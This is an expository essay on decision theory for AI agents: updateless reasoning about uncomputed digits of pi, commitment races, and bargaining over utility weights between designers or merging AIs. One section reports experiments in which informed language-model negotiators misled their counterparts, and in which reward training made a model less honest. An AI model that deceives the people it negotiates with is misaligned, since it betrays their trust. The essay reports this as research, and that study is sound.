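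It is also hard for A to prove that it does not know a digit. No statement can prove this, whereas A can prove that it knows the digit by stating it and letting B check. The insurance applicant has the same problem, although a clinic's records may help. Conditional disclosure can reveal the state of an army to inspectors, but to prove A's ignorance it would have to cover every computation A has run, including any on machines unknown to B.

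The least familiar difficulty is that A might settle the digit while deciding whether to sign, because it has to estimate what each party could produce, check Omega's account and predict what B will do. A house buyer faces something similar when a survey meant to establish the price also reveals a hidden fault. But the buyer usually knows what kinds of thing a survey can reveal, whereas A may not know which calculation will settle the digit until it has done it. The parties can avoid this problem if they can write the deal without the answer, as in the one-and-ten example. If they need the answer to decide what to produce, they can sign a deal that covers both results and compute afterwards.

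### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that for everything an agent might learn, from the trillionth digit of pi to Fermat's Last Theorem, it must choose between acting on the fact and keeping the benefit of ignoring it. With a digit of pi, the benefit is that the agent can coordinate with the version of itself that would have existed if the digit had been different.

Soto argued that an agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem applies to how it decides. If its way of deciding depends on all the facts, the agent has already lost the benefit of ignoring some of them. If it does not, the agent has committed in advance to leaving those facts out.

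He acknowledged that the trade-off would disappear if the agent could foresee exactly when a fact would be useful. Suppose the only use for a digit is to answer a question on a television quiz. The agent can then resolve to calculate the digit if the host asks, and to act everywhere else as if it did not know the digit. But an agent rarely knows in advance which facts it will need, or even which facts it will come across.

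#### When the agent can simulate its predictor

Extra computing power seems to make an agent worse off in the earlier problem where it can work out whether a predictor has filled a closed box. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and a second box always contains $1,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits the problem to Gary Drescher and an earlier formal model to Slepnev. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, an index of posts on the subject, attributes the post to a user called orthonormal. The post describes two versions of the problem in which the agent and the predictor search for proofs, one using Peano arithmetic and the other using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

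The agent looks for a proof that some choice brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and makes the first choice for which it finds one. Suppose the predictor can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can prove that the predictor will be right about it, so it can prove that taking only the closed box brings $1,000,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes only the closed box and gets the $1,000,000.

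If the predictor has ZFC and the length limit, and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, the agent can work out what the predictor did. The agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 if the closed box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty, and takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this within its limit, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

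The agent in the second version has more computing power but weaker axioms, and a commenter noted that this complicates the lesson. It cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's are consistent, so arguably it is right to take both boxes. The commenter still found the result worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box would bring nothing and does not prove that it would bring the million. The two versions therefore show that an agent can do better by relying on a general proof that the predictor is accurate than by checking what the predictor did, but they do not show that computing power alone is harmful.

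#### Whether a good updateless agent can be harmed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that Soto had described updateless agents as if they were afraid of information. In his view, such an agent never needs to stay ignorant. It responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning the fact cannot spoil its coordination with other possible versions of itself. Learning could hurt it only if another agent punished it just for having learned something, and Yudkowsky thought the punishing agent would lose by doing so.

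Another commenter argued similarly that, at worst, an agent can do what it would have done in ignorance. If a program calculates that an observation would harm it, its designers can use the details of the calculation to find where it would misuse the information and correct that part of its policy.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent may learn whatever it likes, and said that he had exaggerated its fear of learning when writing for a general audience. He was concerned with whether the agent should let its later actions depend on a fact. The agent makes this choice using its early beliefs, which may be poor, and no rule gives the right answer for every set of beliefs. Two updateless agents with different early beliefs may choose incompatible policies. He knew of no convincing argument that superintelligent agents would end up with beliefs that let them coordinate.

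Yudkowsky's reply is correct about the second of the four cases, since an updateless A can compute the digit after signing, or even without a signature, and still hand over control. The reply doesn't settle the third case, where A computes the digit in secret and signs only if it is even. At A's original 50% odds, this policy is worth 5.5 to A, which is more than signing without knowing the digit. Learning the digit harms B but not A, and being updateless gives A no reason to refrain. A has a reason to refrain only if B can predict A's policy, or at least suspects it enough to refuse to sign.

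Another participant defended the proposal that agents should be updateless about observations but not about logic, arguing that it would never discourage clear thinking. The participant accepted that such an agent would lose in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, but thought such cases would be rare and that the agent could prepare for them by building another agent. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be cleanly separated. He also pointed out that an agent would have to choose its preparations before thinking much about them, and that other agents might not follow the same rule.

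A different reply is that the problem is one of timing. The agent can first choose its policy by reasoning simple enough for others to follow, and only then apply the policy to what it knows. Demski's early policy selection works this way, and Soto favoured a version in which the part of the agent that chooses policies also learns, but slowly. He thought any problem this did not solve was unsolvable in principle.

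### Commitment races

The trade-off becomes more dangerous when the unknown fact is what another agent will do. In a game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see whether the other will swerve can always avoid a crash. But if the other driver knows the first is waiting, they will keep going straight, and the first has to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit to going straight before learning the other's choice, and if both do so, they crash.

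This is a commitment race. Soto stressed that a driver can learn too much without looking at the other car, because just thinking about the other driver's incentives may reveal that the other is likely to go straight. A driver who fears this may commit after very little thought, when their beliefs are least informed.

One commenter did not see how updateless agents could race, since each is only calculating a decision that its program already determines. Soto replied that before the calculation, each agent is logically uncertain about the other's decision and its own, just as A is uncertain about a digit. The race can begin if an agent believes that committing to an aggressive demand makes the other more likely to give in, perhaps because the other is simulating it. He admitted that such beliefs may be unusual, but thought that an AI might hold them early in its development.

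He also doubted that greater intelligence would remove the problem. A Go player that gets smarter still finds it just as hard to beat a copy of itself, even though it beats humans more easily. Agents that become better at coordinating may also become better at taking a little more for themselves.

When neither A nor B knows the digit, both gain because each can offer the other something, whereas a driver in a commitment race who avoids learning the other's plan hopes to gain at the other's expense. Not knowing the digit therefore does not stop A and B from racing over the terms of their deal. In the even-odds example, an equal exchange is an obvious compromise, but if A has a 95% chance of winning, they have to bargain over how much A keeps, and each may want to commit to its demand first.

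#### Choosing a demand without looking

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains in more detail why bargainers might do this. The post comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems. DiGiovanni assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, can use programs to make credible commitments and have overcome any problem of private information, then asks why they might still make incompatible demands.

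Suppose Alice has registered her program on a trusted server, and Bob can read it before choosing his own. Reading it would let him make sure that their demands are compatible. But Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob read it first, and she has reason to, because an agent that reads her program probably plans to adjust to it. Reading the program therefore lets Bob avoid conflict, but may get him a worse deal than he could get by committing without reading it and risking conflict.

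Bob could instead commit to a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands conflict. Alice then has a reason to demand more from any program that concedes this way. DiGiovanni notes that a renegotiation program can avoid this if it revises its first demand only when the other program has not raised its own in response to the offer to renegotiate, so Alice cannot gain by raising hers.

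Alice and Bob might also expect to make the same choice because they reason alike. DiGiovanni thinks a shared decision theory is not enough for this, since the two agents could still model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. He argues that agents may have good reasons not to learn about each other before committing, so we should not assume that their strategies will end up in equilibrium. He doesn't conclude that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is rational.

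He also warns against assuming that information about the other party is always harmful. Bob has a reason to avoid learning Alice's demand because she can make her program punish him for it. To conclude that he should ignore some other fact about her, we would need a similar account of how knowing it would hurt him. The four cases provide such an account for the digit, since an agent that knows before the deal exists that it has won will not sign.

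### What language models do with private information

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how language models bargain when they know different things. The models played a buyer and a seller negotiating over ordinary goods such as rice, soap and canned tuna. Each had a private limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

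The experiments vary who knows the other side's limit: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that does not know the exact limit knows the range from which the experimenters drew it. Each of five models negotiated against itself 320 times, with eight trials for each combination of ten goods and four information conditions.

The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every condition. When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side did better, the opposite of what theory predicts.

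| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gains | Uninformed seller's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, this happens because the uninformed agent opens with an ambitious price and the informed agent drifts towards it instead of exploiting what it knows. This differs from the case of a driver who gains a bargaining advantage by committing without looking. The experiments do not show that the uninformed agents chose to remain ignorant or understood that ignorance could help them.

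The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against their own interest, with 2 for withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, its average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. The uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 on a similar scale of credulity, slightly more trusting than the midpoint. Because GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, the comparison between models is less reliable than the general pattern.

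The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to its own share of the gains. Training only the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gains in the condition used for training. Training only the seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. The trained buyer also became less honest by 0.35 points, and the trained seller by up to 0.72. One trained seller pushed the average price so high that the buyer lost money by trading.

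Training one model to play both roles against itself moved prices in the seller's favour instead of producing an even split. The agents also closed fewer deals. When at least one side lacked information, this reduced total gains by up to 14% of what was available. An agent trained to bargain for itself may therefore fail to close a deal that both sides want, although this training used only one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

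All of these experiments test private information rather than uncomputed facts. The experimenters draw each limit at random and either tell an agent what it is or withhold it, and an agent that isn't told cannot calculate it. A test of the deal between A and B would have to use a fact that the models could work out during the negotiation and record whether they did so before signing.

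## Two designers of one AI: fixing the weights now or bargaining later

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai left open whether two people building one AI should fix the weights on their utility functions now or let the AI set them later with a bargaining solution. The two people could also bargain now over complete policies for the AI, as A and B did before the coin flip.

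Suppose the AI will control one unit of a resource such as energy. It spends a share s on designer A's goal and the rest on designer B's, with diminishing returns to both. One goal will turn out to be easy to serve and the other hard. If B's goal is the easy one, A gets √s and B gets 10√(1 − s). If A's goal is the easy one, A gets 10√s and B gets √(1 − s). The designers think the two cases equally likely. If they fail to agree, they build nothing and both get zero.

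Suppose they leave the bargaining to the AI. It finds out which goal is easy and then applies Nash's solution. Whichever goal is easy, the product of the two utilities is 10√(s(1 − s)), which is largest when s is one half. Each designer gets 0.71 if their own goal is hard and 7.07 if it is easy, an average of 3.89. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and the relative utilitarian solution also split the resource equally when applied at this stage.

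If the designers bargain now over policies, Nash's solution treats them alike and makes their expected utilities as large as possible. When B's goal is easy, the AI maximises √s + 10√(1 − s), so it chooses s to satisfy

1/√s = 10/√(1 − s), which gives s = 1/101.

The designer with the hard goal gets about 1% of the resource and a utility of 0.10, while the other gets a utility of 9.95. Neither knows yet which of them has the hard goal, so each has an expected utility of 5.02. Compared with an equal split, the designer with the hard goal loses 0.61 and the other gains 2.88.

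The designers could instead guess the weights without doing this arithmetic. If they guess that both utilities should count equally, the AI does what the early bargain requires, and each designer expects 5.02. If they count A's utility twice as much as B's, the error does little harm, since A expects 5.09 and B 4.93. If they count it ten times as much, A expects 5.35 and B 3.54, so B would have done better to wait. An error this large is easy to make, because it occurs if the designers intend equal weights but A reports its utility in units a tenth of the size.

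Wei Dai expected that weights chosen now would look wrong once the AI knew what it could achieve, and here they do look wrong to the designer who ends up with 1% of the resource. But only the exchange rate between the two utilities stays fixed, and the AI still uses everything it learns when it decides how to spend the resource. By the fixed-weight theorem, the early bargain is equivalent to a pair of fixed weights. Letting the AI change the weights after it learns which goal is easy lowers each designer's expected utility by 1.13 units.

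### Guessed weights at uneven odds

Equal weights are a good guess only because each designer has an even chance of having the easy goal. The table shows what A and B expect, in that order, if A's goal is more likely to be the easy one.

| Chance that A's goal is easy | Equal weights fixed now | Nash's solution applied later | Nash's solution applied now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.02, 5.02 | 3.89, 3.89 | 5.02, 5.02 |
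| 95% | 9.46, 0.59 | 6.75, 1.03 | 7.69, 1.06 |
| 99% | 9.85, 0.20 | 7.01, 0.77 | 7.24, 0.78 |

At 99%, equal weights leave B with almost nothing, and B would rather bargain later. An early bargain over policies is still slightly better for B than bargaining later, and clearly better for A. The early bargain makes a unit of B's utility count for about 7.3 times as much as a unit of A's at 95%, and 9.3 times as much at 99%. The advantage of bargaining early shrinks as the odds become more lopsided, because the designers are less likely to end up in the other case and so have less to trade.

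Wei Dai also asked whether the designers should bargain as if they knew even less than they do. Suppose they think A's goal is 95% likely to be the easy one but bargain as if the odds were even. They will choose equal weights, which raises A's expectation from 7.69 to 9.46 and lowers B's from 1.06 to 0.59, so B has no reason to agree. In the one-and-ten example, the same pretence would hurt the likely winner, because it would have to give its control away. Pretending to know less therefore shifts the bargain in somebody's favour, and the designers would have to bargain over how much of their knowledge to ignore.

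### Merging two AIs into one

Wei Dai had earlier considered fixed weights as a way for AIs to cooperate. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), he compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to spend resources on bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some deals because they have different information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the companies then have to make sure that the people running the new company act in its interest. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utilities and giving it everything they own and know. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, which he thought much easier than verifying the code of an AI that is already running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one.

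Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008), Wei Dai described two cases in which the AIs would refuse to merge. In the first, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. A merged AI that adds the two utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If the AIs know beforehand which goal that is, the AI with the other goal gains nothing by merging. Both might agree to a merger that gave each goal a chance of nearly 50%, but a standard utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to the better of its two prizes. He inferred that rational AIs might only be willing to merge into an AI that is irrational by the usual definition.

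The AIs can avoid this by tossing a coin they both trust and then building an AI that maximises the winner's utility. The fixed-weight theorem allows for such lotteries. If staples would succeed 51% of the time and paperclips 49%, weights in the ratio 49 to 51 make the merged AI indifferent between the goals, and the coin toss is one of many policies that maximise the weighted sum. The weights alone don't determine which of these policies the merged AI follows, so the two AIs have to specify the lottery as well.

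In the other case, the AIs have different beliefs. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. In July, Wei Dai had suggested that merging AIs could average their probabilities as well as their utilities. An AI built this way would give each guess a 45% chance, value a try at 1.35, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

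### When the designers assign different probabilities

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how an AI should serve two parties who disagree in this way. In his model, two players choose a policy for a machine that will receive observations and act on them. Each player has a utility function and a set of beliefs about how the world works and what the machine will observe. To judge whether a policy is Pareto optimal, Critch calculates each player's expected utility from that player's own beliefs. The main steps of his argument are these:

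1. The machine can choose at random between policies before it starts, so, as in the fixed-weight theorem, every Pareto optimal policy maximises w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B] for some fixed weights. E_A is an expectation under A's beliefs, and E_B is one under B's.
2. Each expectation is a sum over everything the machine might observe. For A, it is Σ P_A(o) E_A[U_A | o], where P_A(o) is the probability A gave to the observation o.
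3. What the machine does after one observation does not limit what it can do after another. It can therefore maximise each term of the sum separately.
4. After observing o, the machine must maximise w_A P_A(o) E_A[U_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[U_B | o].

Each player's weight is multiplied by the probability that player had given to what the machine observed. Suppose the weights start equal, and A gave "the digit is even" probability 0.8 and B gave it 0.5. If the digit is even, the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1. If it is odd, the ratio becomes 0.2/0.5, or 0.4 to 1. If the players had agreed on the probabilities, the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 1, as in the fixed-weight theorem.

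Critch compares this to settling a bet. To isolate the effect of the bet, suppose the digit does not affect how easily the AI can serve either goal, so A always gets √s and B always gets √(1 − s). An equal split gives each designer 0.71. With the shifting weights, the AI gives A 72% of the resource if the digit is even and 14% if it is odd. By their own probabilities, A then expects 0.75 and B expects 0.73, though one of them will have lost the bet once the digit is known.

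The gain can be larger, as in Critch's example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. If it instead uses each person's updated beliefs and keeps their weights fixed and equal, it always cuts the cake in half, and each gets 20. Critch proves that any fixed weights leave at least one of them worse off than the color-based rule does.

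Critch's machine also avoids the problem with the safe. It must calculate each party's expected utility using that party's own beliefs, so it never averages two 90% guesses into two 45% ones. It can at least reproduce what the two AIs would have done separately.

The theorem does not specify the starting weights. A policy that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. Critch lists gaps that a usable negotiation procedure would have to fill, the first of which is respect for what each player could get without a deal.

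### Whether the theorem covers uncomputed facts

Critch wrote about observations, whereas the designers disagree about facts that the AI will calculate. His proof assumes little about the probabilities, though. The sum in the second step still splits into separate cases if A's probabilities for "even" and "odd" are 0.8 and 0.3. A logical inductor could assign such probabilities on any given day, because the theory guarantees nothing until the limit. The AI would multiply A's weight by 0.8 or 0.3 as before, but A's valuations would not make sense as expectations. A would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that together pay exactly $1, and B could write a contract that exploits this.

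Before choosing the starting weights, the designers also have to estimate what each policy would give them in both cases, including the impossible one. After that, the AI needs only a record of the probabilities the designers gave to the result it found. It doesn't have to work out what would have happened if the digit had been different.

For one digit, or a fixed list of them, the designers can therefore treat the calculation as a sealed device whose result reaches the AI as an input, and the proof holds. But an AI that keeps learning mathematics will learn facts that neither designer thought of, so neither will have given probabilities for them. The AI could estimate the probabilities each designer would have given, but it would then have to model two weaker reasoners. Critch's players also change their beliefs only when they observe something new, while a designer may change a probability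 just by thinking for longer.

The third step fails if someone predicts the AI, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging, because what the AI would do in one case then affects what it receives in another. Critch acknowledges that his model sharply separates the machine from its environment, which he calls highly inappropriate for a machine that others can copy or simulate. He suggests that logical inductors might help with a more realistic model, but he knew of no result that would let such a machine split its decisions by case.

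Differences in computing power raise a more practical problem. Suppose B has calculated twenty digits and is 99% sure of the parity of each, while A thinks each digit is equally likely to be odd or even. If B is right about all twenty, B's weight relative to A's grows by a factor of (0.99/0.5)^20, or more than 850,000, and the AI then serves B almost exclusively. A might still sign such a contract, because by A's own probabilities B has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right about every digit.

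However, if B is more confident because it has done more calculation, its 99% is evidence about the digit, and A should move its own estimate towards B's instead of betting against it. Critch assumes that each player knows the other's final beliefs and has already decided not to revise their own in response. He calls this assumption critical, and considers it unrealistic when one player knows that the other has seen something they have not. He suggests that a player in A's position might give up some control over the machine in exchange for what the other player knows. He also warns that players may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, as B would if it had calculated the digits in secret.

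### How much talk it takes to agree

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two honest and rational agents who started with the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long they would have to talk to get there. In the simplest procedure he studied, the agents take turns announcing their current estimates, and each revises their own after hearing the other's. To bring the estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need a number of messages of order

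1/(δε²).

If ε and δ are both 0.1, this comes to a thousand messages, up to a constant factor. The number does not depend on how much the agents know, and two bits per message are enough.

Such agents would converge faster than most people do. If A announces 80% after B has said 50%, A should expect B's next estimate to be 80% on average. B's actual estimate may be higher or lower, depending on what else B knows, but A has no reason to expect B to compromise at 65%.

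Aaronson also considered agents with limited computing power. They cannot calculate their estimates exactly, so they sample possible states of the world and add a little random noise to their messages to hide small errors. Someone reading their conversation could not tell them apart from perfect reasoners. The computing time again does not depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When δ and ε are both 0.1, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is not practical.

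The limits on these agents differ from those that matter for a digit of pi. Aaronson gives them a subroutine that calculates the relevant quantity for any state of the world they specify. A digit of pi is the same in every state, so one call to the subroutine would settle it. To apply the result to A and B, we would have to suppose that they share a logical prior and treat each partial calculation as evidence about which mathematical possibility is true. They could then agree with each other after relatively few messages, but both might still settle on 70% for a digit that is odd.

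If the designers have different priors, they may not agree however long they talk, and Aaronson regards the origin of such differences as the real puzzle. He asks why anyone should favour their own prior over another person's when they might have been born with the other one. The question applies even more strongly to two AIs, which may weight false theories of arithmetic differently only because different programmers chose the weights.

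#### Imprecise beliefs

The designers may not have exact probabilities. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) studies contracts between parties who sign before they know the state of the world and whose beliefs may be imprecise. A party might assign 0.3 to "even" and 0.3 to "odd" and leave the remaining 0.4 unassigned. When valuing a contract, the party adds the unassigned 0.4 to whichever result pays less. A contract that pays x in one case and a smaller amount y in the other is then worth 0.3x + 0.7y.

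Under this rule, the early bargain, which gives each designer 9.95 or 0.10, is worth 3.05 to each of them. Waiting yields 7.07 or 0.71 and is worth 2.62. An early contract is still better, although the designers would prefer one that gives the hard goal about 5% of the resource instead of 1%, which would be worth 3.08. The vaguer their beliefs, the closer the best symmetric contract is to an equal split. When they assign only 1/11 to each result, that contract is an equal split, and contracting early gains them nothing.

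Grabisch and Lorenzini look for contracts among several parties that no subgroup would abandon for a separate contract among its own members. If all the parties share the same exact probabilities, a contract is stable in this sense if and only if every subgroup expects at least as much in total as it could get by itself. If they share the same imprecise beliefs, this condition is enough for stability but may not be necessary. If their imprecise beliefs differ, as the designers' probably do, no such characterisation of stable contracts is available.

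### The costs of waiting and of deciding too soon

The arithmetic so far favours bargaining early, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar case for much larger deals. Its main example is an agreement between the United States and China, reached before either knows which will dominate through advanced AI. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1, and values resources by their logarithm. The gamble is worth the same to each as 100 units for certain, whereas an even split guarantees each 5,000. The expected benefit of a deal falls as they learn more, and once one side's chance of dominating rises above about 92%, that side will refuse an even split. In another example, which depends on an uncomputed fact, two mathematicians whose work relies on opposite answers to an unproved conjecture agree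 that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other.

Waiting is also less valuable if the later bargaining can fail. An AI that contains both utility functions and a fixed formula has nothing to negotiate, but talks may break down if the designers leave the formula open or each build a separate AI to negotiate for them. In the example, a 20% risk of ending up with nothing would lower the value of waiting from 3.89 to 3.11. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how talks might fail between AIs that can bind their successors: each commits its successor to demanding 60% of a resource before it can see that the other has done the same.

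The agenda proposes limiting the damage with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, the agents might make the same demands as before but agree that, if the talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They do not have to agree on what would be fair. If A and B used a simulated war in which each had an even chance of winning the whole resource, a breakdown would be worth 2.75 to each instead of zero. That is still less than either kind of bargain gives them when it succeeds.

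An agent may not want to take part, however, because the other agent may demand more if breakdown becomes less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers requiring each agent to make the same demands as it would have if the other had refused to take part. A stricter condition would require each agent to make the demands it would have made had it known about the refusal in advance. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other would refuse, meets the first requirement but not the stricter one. The agents may also insist on different safe improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Some improvements may work only if the agents adopt them before making any other commitments, so an early contract could rule them out.

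Deciding early is also risky, because the designers may misunderstand what they are giving up. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. Similarly, A might describe its utility function badly or not think of a goal it will care about later. Forethought suggests letting a future AI model cancel a deal that was unwise given what the parties could have known when they made it. Such a mistake is hard to distinguish from ordinary regret at having lost, especially when it is the loser who asks to cancel the deal.

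Renegotiating at fixed intervals would also limit mistakes. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But by the time of a review, one party may have become stronger and able to demand better terms, in which case the parties lose much of what they gained by agreeing early. They may even race to become the stronger party before the review.

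A cap on how much the parties can commit does not have this problem. If the designers apply the early bargain to half of the resource and let the AI divide the other half equally, the hard goal gets about a quarter of the resource and each designer expects 4.57, which is 60% of the way from 3.89 to 5.02. Forethought mentions 10% as a possible cap, and with that each designer would expect 4.04. Because returns diminish, the first part of the resource that the designers commit brings a disproportionate share of the gain, so they can keep a good deal in reserve while giving up only a moderate part of the gain.

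One of the first comments under Wei Dai's post applied his question to a single person with conflicting aims. The commenter argued that, without logical uncertainty, the conflicting selves should merge into one agent with a weighted average of their utility functions. But if the right weights depend on facts the person has not worked out, it may be better to keep the selves separate until the person knows more. Someone replied that keeping them separate was the safe default anyway, since little is lost by keeping information that might turn out to be relevant.

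The example of the two designers suggests that a person with two aims can keep both on record and still settle now how to trade one against the other. If the person renegotiates that trade-off whenever a new fact comes in, the person will serve both aims less well, for the same reason that A and B lose by waiting. Critch's theorem gives another reason to keep both aims on record. If the aims come with different expectations about the world, their weights have to shift as the facts come in, and nobody can make that adjustment after reducing the aims to a single average. Critch suggests that the shift might feel like finding the answer to a moral question to a person who behaves roughly in this way.
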